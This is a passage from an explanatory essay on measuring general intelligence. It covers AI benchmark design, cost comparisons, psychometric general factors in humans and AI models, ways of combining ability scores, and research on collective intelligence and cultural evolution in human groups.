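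Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI by examining its code. Once the distribution of problems is fixed, though, a tester can still test a system on problems drawn from it at random. If the system solves all of the first 59, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, because a system that failed 5% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of solving 59 in a row.

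### Stating the range and the budget

"General" is well posed once the claim states a range of problems and a budget. Ben could write his claim as follows:

> With budget B, system S solves a larger share than people H of new problems drawn by rule D from range T.

A tester could list the problems that surprised 500 small firms in the past year, keep only those that arose after the model's training ended, and draw 200 of them at random. The model is then unlikely to have seen the answers, although some problems will resemble older ones. The tester could also grade each problem by how different it is from anything published before, and check whether the model's success rate falls faster than people's as the problems become less familiar. If it does, preparation probably explains much of the model's score.

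Whether an AI beats people can depend on whether the budget is measured in moves or money. Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player but cost far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. At people's 42% success rate on the public games, this comes to about $35 per game solved. The private games are harder, so the human cost there is probably higher, but it would have to be almost ten times as high to match Astra's. Most of the players' pay was for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a session would cost less than a cent as electricity.

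Prices for AI may fall quickly, so whether AI beats humans on cost could change without any change in what the model can learn. Claims about practical use should therefore include a price and a date, while claims about the ability to learn should be based on the number of moves, examples or hours of practice needed.

Training is the hardest part of the budget to equalise, because Astra and a person can't be given the same past experience. Ben can leave that experience out and compare what the model and people can do from now on, which is what an employer would want to know. If he wants to compare them as learners from the beginning, he has to count the training data too. The model's performance is then divided by a very large budget, because it has read more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

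## Measuring general ability with batteries of cognitive tests

Ben's test requires specifying a range of problems and drawing a fair sample from it. Psychologists measure general ability in people with much less, often a dozen short tests that don't resemble a job. This works because people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others. Whether a similar set of tests, or *battery*, works for AI depends partly on whether AI scores follow the same pattern.

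### The common factor in human scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Somebody with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at picturing rotated shapes and repeating lists of numbers. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

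Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could produce the correlations. In the simplest version, the score of person $p$ on test $t$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

$$z_{pt} = \lambda_t\, g_p + e_{pt}$$

Here $g_p$ is the person's position on the common factor, and the loading $\lambda_t$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The term $e_{pt}$ covers everything else, including luck and skills that only this test needs. If these remainders are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between tests $s$ and $t$ is $\lambda_s\lambda_t$, and the factor accounts for $\lambda_t^2$ of the variance in test $t$. With equal loadings, both quantities are $\lambda^2$. An average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 therefore implies that the factor accounts for roughly 45–50% of the variance. In human studies the figure is typically 40–50%.

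This means *g* describes differences between people. If everyone's score on every test rose by 20 points, the correlations would stay the same, and so would *g*. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no *g*, although people could reason as well as they do now. A person's *g* score gives their position among the people who took the tests, not an absolute amount of ability. Researchers have also found general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans, but a dog's high score only means that it did well compared with the other dogs tested.

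Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy, and later writers have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. Other theories explain the pattern without a single cause. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, or abilities may help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Psychometric *g* predicts exam results and job performance whichever theory is right.

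### Why the human pattern need not apply to machines

A short battery is informative because testers can use its results to infer something about abilities they didn't test. For example, fast, accurate arithmetic is some evidence that a person has a good vocabulary. This inference relies on a correlation among people that doesn't hold among calculators, so a pocket calculator's arithmetic is no evidence of its vocabulary.

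Language models are much less lopsided than calculators, but they have the same problem. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 publicly downloadable models on text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people. When repeating nine digits in order, the models were 75% accurate and people were 33% accurate. When repeating three digits backwards, the models were 61% accurate and people were 96% accurate. The digits stayed visible to the models, so neither result measures how much they can hold in memory. Still, using the result on the hard task to predict the result on the easy one would be reasonable for a person but badly wrong for these models.

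Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups that psychologists would recognise, such as working memory and cognitive control. If models' abilities were structured like people's, their scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict their score on the remaining one. These groups weren't reliably better for prediction than random groups of the same size. Ilić and Gignac similarly tried to fit a structure of four human abilities to AI scores and couldn't get an interpretable result. The leading commercial models are larger than those in CogBattery, but the larger models in CogBattery weren't consistently more like people than the smaller ones.

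### A common factor across AI models

AI models have a strong common factor of their own. Ilić and Gignac analyzed scores for 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, a larger share than in people.

Some of that extra strength comes from the tests. Several had more than a thousand questions, which would exhaust a person but gives very reliable scores for a model. None covered spatial ability, which made the tests more alike, and similar tests correlate more. Even so, the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

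Later studies agree that one factor dominates but disagree on how much of the variance in scores it explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a more varied collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that the figure was about half. A 2023 study instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that researchers haven't yet tested AI on a wide enough range of abilities.

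Krakauer's figure of 90% is the highest, but it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Krakauer then removed the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. The average doesn't support that conclusion, because the method more or less guarantees it. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component, so once it is gone, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With $k$ benchmarks whose remaining scores vary by similar amounts, the average correlation has to be about

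$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics still went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

### Ability, scale or training data

Unlike successive generations of children, new AI models are designed to beat their predecessors on tests. In a sample that covers several years, later models therefore score higher than early ones across the tests, which would produce a common factor by itself. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains part of the factor but not most of it.

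Larger models also tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general-factor scores and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Squaring this gives 29%, the share of the variance in scores associated with size. Larger models may really be more able, so the correlation doesn't show that the factor is an illusion.

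Training data is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that has read more textbooks will do better at law, medicine and history without necessarily being better at new kinds of problems. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and expertise. Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency is meant to separate the two.

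Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. A smaller second component in the data slightly favours the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models' mathematics hadn't improved as much. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

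A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. If the general factor predicted the results, that would be evidence for the deep world. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual for it. For now, the factor is good evidence that some models are better than others across familiar kinds of test, but much weaker evidence that the same models would lead on something new.

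### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

A tester who doesn't want to rely on correlations can test every major ability directly. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, does this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of factor analyses. The model has *g* at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten from the rest. Each of the ten counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% is supposed to mean AGI.

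| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper would know that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 70% |
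| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Find the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 60% |
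| Speed | Read, write and calculate quickly | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 the project's website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% isn't an estimate for current AI. The zero for memory storage may well be out of date, because developers now build memory systems around their models, like the one that helped GPT-6 Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, remembering a client for a year is much harder than remembering a game for an hour.

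The human benchmark is less definite than the table suggests. A score of 100% means mastery of everything in the battery, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as having a college degree. GPT-5 scored 57%, which is 43 points below full mastery but would be only 23 points below a typical graduate if that graduate scored 80%. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with people.

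The division into ten abilities also affects the total score. The definition's proponents count memory storage and memory retrieval separately, while the list of 16 broad abilities treats them as one. If they were one ability, with a score halfway between the two, GPT-5's total would be 61%. The proponents also chose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores, though Aguilera Briones counts it in the definition's favour that the abilities come from an established theory that the proponents can't revise to suit themselves.

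It can also be hard to know what a test has measured. Reynolds (2026) gives an example from law in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. All of a model's correct answers on a test may fit both the label "general legal reasoning" and the label "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". But the two labels lead to different predictions about what will happen when a client's question requires the model to find the current law itself. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help researchers choose between them. Psychologists have decades of evidence on what a high score predicts for people outside the test, but researchers need separate evidence for AI.

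### Ten faculties and a sample of people

The Google DeepMind framework described earlier also has ten parts, which Burnell and colleagues call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed alongside the faculties but don't count it as one, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

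One of their example profiles belongs to a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties. They describe it as matching the abilities of at least 50% of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on every faculty, and people's scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between any two faculties. The share of people who are below the system on all ten is then

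$$\frac{1}{10+1} \approx 9\%$$

If a system scores just above the human median on each of ten faculties and *g* is fairly strong, about 9% of people are below the system on all ten. Another 9% are above it on all ten, and the remaining 82% are better than the system at some and worse at others. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below it on all ten. The strength of *g* in people therefore affects how impressive such a profile is, but even with a fairly strong *g*, a system that is above the median at everything outperforms far fewer than half of all people at everything.

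Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with hypothetical profiles and don't score any real model. They found large gaps in the available tests, especially for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle invited the public to design tests for those four and for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of the winners, describes building a benchmark for executive functions. Researchers still have to give a new test to a large, representative group of people before they can use it to rank a model against them.

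### Turning ten scores into one

If an AI scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its average is 90%, but its minimum and its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) are both 0%. The table shows how these three measures change if the tenth score improves.

| Rule | Tenth ability at 0% | At 1% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90.1% | 93% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 63% | 89% |
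| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 81% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |

All four belong to one family. For $n$ scores $s_i$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, the formula approaches the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

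As with scores on separate tasks, an average suits an employer who can give somebody else the work the AI does badly, and the minimum suits work that a single weakness would ruin. The geometric mean suits a job that needs one success from each ability. If the chances of success are independent, the AI completes the job with probability $s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$, where $s_i$ is the chance of succeeding with ability $i$. Replacing every $s_i$ with their geometric mean would give the same probability. When the scores are speeds and the job contains equal amounts of each kind of work, the harmonic mean gives the overall speed.

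Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average is the wrong measure of general intelligence itself, because general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability. Part of the argument is that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, and that people with extremely uneven abilities are usually impaired. Fourati therefore averages $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

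The objection to averages is sound for many jobs, but the new number isn't much more reliable. Fourati notes that 24% is closer than the average to GPT-5's scores of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, but the percentages measure different things, so their closeness means little. The stricter rules are also very sensitive to scores near zero. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the formula replaces zero with one millionth. With the same test results, replacing zero with 1% would give about 39%, and counting memory storage and retrieval as one ability would give 54% with no replacement needed.

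Testers can find out whether a strength makes up for a weakness. Models with poor long-term memory can process a great deal of text at once, and models that recall facts incorrectly can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they give an illusion of generality. They expect that processing long texts will fail as a substitute for memory when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Testers can check this by giving an AI a task that lasts for weeks, and if it succeeds, an employer has little reason to care that it used a workaround.

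Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores along with the total.

### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers object to any rule for combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise the "linear model", which places all minds on one scale and assumes that AI moves up it from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far above people in some respects and far below them in others.

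Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but they see no natural way to list or weight the goals and environments. One choice of list and weights could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible choice would give a very different number. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they also reject human abilities as a neutral standard.

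Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Image classifiers, for example, can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. A bizarre failure on one task doesn't refute a claim of high general ability, though critics treat such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ score doesn't establish that an AI has high general ability either, because the link between IQ tests and wider abilities has been found only in humans.

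The results in CogBattery are consistent with this. The Stroop task involves naming a colour while ignoring a word that names a different colour. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' accuracy from 93% to 56%, so a test of simple colour naming would have shown little of this difference.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is more convincing for comparisons between different kinds of mind than for comparisons between people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. An average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 isn't poor, although it leaves plenty of room for individual strengths and weaknesses.

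### How much a rough ranking predicts

A defender of ranking can accept all of this and reply that a scale may be useful without being natural or exact. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a different type of benchmark about three times in four. With a correlation of 0.5, as in people, it would do so two times in three. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several mental abilities, also found that, among newer models such as GPT-5.4 Pro, those that ranked high overall ranked high in most categories.

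This supports indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. For a task that nobody has tested, the model with the higher index is a good first choice. The ranking is more reliable for models released years apart than for close competitors. The size of the gap between two scores is less informative than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

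But a ranking of models doesn't say where people belong in it. Here are made-up scores for three models and three people.

| | Mathematics | Remembering last month's work |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 100 | 30 |
| Gita | 40 | 70 |
| Hugo | 50 | 80 |
| Ines | 60 | 90 |

The two scores have a correlation of 1 among the models and among the people, so each group has a clear ranking from worst to best. But every model scored higher than every person at mathematics and lower than every person at remembering, and across all six the correlation is −0.79. A common factor within each group, however strong, doesn't determine whether Model 3 is more intelligent than Ines. That depends on how much weight each score gets, and reasonable people will choose different weights.

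The weights would stop mattering if the models also overtook people at remembering. The case against the linear model therefore weakens the idea of "human-level" AI more than the idea of superintelligence, because only the first requires strengths and weaknesses to balance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that superintelligence is likely because they think AI and human brains work so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. They may be right, but their forecast doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. People's lead on ARC-AGI-3 looked like such an advantage in March 2026, but it was gone by September.

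## Establishing what groups of people can do that individuals cannot

Gita, Hugo and Ines took their tests separately, so their scores aren't enough to determine what the three could do as a team. Chloe would want to know that, because she reads "smarter than humans" as a claim about what people achieve together.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence by comparing a group with its best member. If $f_i(x)$ is what member $i$ achieves alone on task $x$, and $g(x)$ is what the group achieves by interacting, the group shows collective intelligence when

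$$g(x) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

A group must outperform its best member, not just its average one. Because the definition doesn't mention time, it includes both tasks that a group only finishes sooner and tasks that an individual could never finish. Ten people can dig a ditch in a day that would take the best of them two weeks, but nobody could build an airliner alone from raw materials in a lifetime.

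### Division of labour

In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided the 18 or so steps in making a pin and produced about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20 a day. Ten such men would have made fewer than 200 between them, so by his estimate dividing the work multiplied their output at least 240 times.

Dividing the work in a pin factory mostly makes production faster. In skilled work, it also reduces how much each person has to learn. If a hospital needs 30 specialities and each takes ten years to learn, one doctor would need 300 years to master them all, but 30 doctors can learn one each in ten years. This is how a group can meet the standard of being the best at each task, which no individual meets.

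The drawback of working in a group is that its members have to coordinate. If all 30 doctors had to keep each other informed, 435 pairs of people would have to stay in touch. Hospitals avoid most of this communication with departments, written notes and rules about who decides.

### Pooling independent judgements

Groups can also gain when everyone does the same job. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the voters. If $n$ people (an odd number) choose between two answers, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

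$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Number of voters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that voting makes a group worse if its members are more often wrong than right. The improvement in the other column requires the voters to judge independently. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters repeat the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only 79% of the time, and even a million voters couldn't get above 80%.

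A majority can also outvote someone who knows better. If one expert who is right 90% of the time votes with ten people who are right 60% of the time, the majority of the 11 is right 81% of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. Even the best possible weighting, which counts the expert's vote as about 5.4 ordinary votes, raises the group's accuracy to only 90.6%. Voting is therefore most useful when no member is much more accurate than the others or nobody can tell who the expert is. Voters also need a list of answers to choose from, so voting can't produce a proof or a design that none of them has thought of.

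### Knowledge that no one person holds

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. A third wrote the bearings in a log and kept the time. A fourth drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. None of them had both the chart and a view of the landmarks. The chart contained measurements that surveyors had made years before.

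Hutchins concluded that navigating the ship was the work of the whole system of people, instruments and procedures. When the ship's main compass failed, the crew had to add several corrections to every bearing by hand. After a few dozen bearings, they were sharing the arithmetic efficiently, in a way nobody had planned.

One trained navigator can do all these steps, and on the open sea one often does. The team's advantage here was speed. Near land the crew needs a new position every few minutes, and the ship could run aground if a correct answer arrives late.

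Markets combine the knowledge of people who never meet. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers worldwide then use less of it or switch to something else, without needing to know why it became scarce. No planner could collect everything those manufacturers know about their own machines and customers, much of which they have never written down. Prices omit whatever nobody pays for, such as the harm from a smelter's smoke, so a market can coordinate millions of people and still produce a result that most of them dislike.

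### Institutions

Markets depend on people keeping their contracts, and it usually takes courts to enforce them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) follows the economist Douglass North in treating institutions as the rules and norms that structure how people deal with each other, and uses the common law as its main example. A judge who decides a new kind of case has to follow, extend or distinguish earlier decisions, and the new decision then constrains later judges. A court can therefore draw on centuries of reasoning, including that of judges who died long ago.

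Institutions also give people a reason to share what they know. An inventor who explains an idea to a buyer has already given it away, so without protection, keeping quiet may be safer. A patent lets the inventor publish the idea and still earn money from it.

Few institutions were designed all at once. Chater and Christiansen (2025) argue in *Social Tinkering* that human culture became complex largely through ad hoc steps that gradually accumulated. The effect of institutions on what people can do is hard to isolate, because countries differ in so many other ways. The division of Korea is the closest thing to an experiment. The two halves shared a language and history when they separated in the 1940s. The South's income per person is now many times the North's, and differences in individual ability can hardly explain the gap.

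### Cumulative culture

People also inherit techniques that they couldn't have invented. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four of which had no other purpose. They needed four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small mistakes ruined the arrow, so somebody starting from nothing would have had little chance of working out how to make one by trial and error. This is *cumulative culture*, the build-up of knowledge and technique over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

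People can improve a technique without understanding it. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in which 14 chains of five people tried to make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a ramp by moving a weight along each spoke. Each person passed their results on to the next in the chain. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the last people understood the physics no better than the first.

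*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how the number of learners affects this process. In each generation, $N$ people try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The model represents their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. Its peak is $\alpha$ below the skill of the person copied, and $\beta$ measures the spread.

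The mean of this distribution is $0.577\beta$ above its peak, so copiers lose $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ on average. But the best of $N$ people is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the group's mean, and that is the person everyone copies next. Putting the gain and the loss together, mean skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill grows only if the number of learners exceeds

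$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

A skill that is hard to copy has a high $\alpha/\beta$. The table gives the critical number for three skills, and the change per generation in units of $\beta$.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

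If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easiest of these skills keeps improving while the middle one starts to decline. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. Doubling the number of learners always adds $0.69\beta$ per generation, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from five million to ten million.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more. At one site the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 about 7,000 years ago to 15:1 about 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Stone tools got somewhat better over the same period. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island,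 of whom 800 to 1,000 would have been learning any one craft.

A rival explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools they didn't need in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator but has a similar climate and similar food. The people there kept nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich assumes that individuals in both places had the same mental abilities, so the difference in technology would come from the group's size and connections.

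Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that models of this kind link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One of those conditions is that learners can identify and copy the most skilled person. The link disappears if children learn only from their parents or if everyone copies the majority.

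Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per generation becomes

$$\Delta \bar{z} = p\,[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Progress slows, but the critical number stays the same unless $p$ is exactly zero. Field studies suggest that $p$ isn't zero. Among the Aka of central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. This answers the point about parents well, but it doesn't establish that people find the single best practitioner in a population of thousands, which the equation still assumes.

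The evidence from real toolkits is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of running out of food. Studies of hunter-gatherers, including one of 34 societies, found no such effect. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the people in each society instead of the people who shared knowledge, who may belong to several societies. Their objection is consistent with the model, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always suppose that a small group with complex tools had more contacts than anyone recorded. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the contacts before looking at the tools.

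### What the laboratory tests found

*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After watching a video demonstration, each player drew an arrowhead or a fishing net in each of 15 rounds. Nets earned more but were complicated and easier to get wrong. Players could see how well the others had done and choose whom to learn from.

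Larger groups were more likely to keep making nets. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a lone player would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. The last column gives the chance that at least one person in a group of $n$ would still be making nets if members acted independently, which is $1 - 0.8^n$.

| Group size | Groups | Groups still making nets | Share | Expected share |
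|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 97% |

The match is close enough that larger groups may have kept the skill just because they had more people who might keep it. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, go further and conclude from the same data that larger groups did worse. Derex and colleagues reply that the reanalysis wrongly treats group members as independent when estimating what one person would do. They also argue that having more people is a real benefit of group size, and they are right that larger groups help this way in most models. But the experiment gives no firm evidence that being in a larger group made each player better at nets, because the individual rate did not rise with group size by a statistically significant amount.

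Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of teachers instead. Over ten laboratory generations, some learners could watch one person from the previous generation and others could watch five. Only those with five teachers improved at an image-editing task, and they did so steadily. A second experiment started with people trained to be experts at tying knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. This is stronger evidence that contact makes individuals more skilled, because learners could combine what different teachers did well.

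Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, got a similar result with jigsaw puzzles. In other experiments, larger groups did not produce more complex folk tales or paper planes that flew farther. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, review evidence that the pattern of connections matters as well as the number of people. More contact isn't always better, because if everyone copies the same early success, nobody explores the alternatives. Partly separate groups may therefore discover more in total.

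Many of these experiments give the larger group more total hours of work. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* compared chains of four people with individuals who came back for four sessions. Testers could use a similar design to find out whether a group does more than one person with the same total time.

### Whether groups have a general ability

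The tests above each used one or two tasks. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others, as individuals tend to. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements and negotiating over scarce resources. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance between groups, about as much as *g* does among individuals. They called this factor *c*, for collective intelligence.

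Surprisingly, *c* correlated less with the members' average intelligence (0.15) or the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19) than with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data in 2017 and disputed that there was a general factor. They found that the factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks, and that a few groups that made little effort on any task could produce such correlations.

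Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a group factor existed but not that it was separate from individual ability. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. Bates and Gupta found no benefit from equal turns at speaking.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This makes it less likely that *c* was an accident of the first samples. It doesn't fully answer Bates and Gupta, because the importance of individual ability depends on how much it varies between groups. Averaging over three random people cuts the variance to a third. If an experimenter also draws all the groups from one university, their average abilities may be so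 similar that teamwork explains most of the remaining differences between groups. Individual ability would explain more of the difference between a group of physicists and a group of ten-year-olds.

The dispute matters less for comparisons with AI than it may seem, because *c*, like *g*, describes differences among those tested. Some groups could be better than others at everything even if every group did worse than its best member.

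### When groups do worse than their best member

Groups are most likely to beat their best member when a member who finds the answer can prove it to the others. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked students to work out a code, in which each letter stood for a digit, by proposing sums. Groups of three, four or five solved it in fewer steps than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals.

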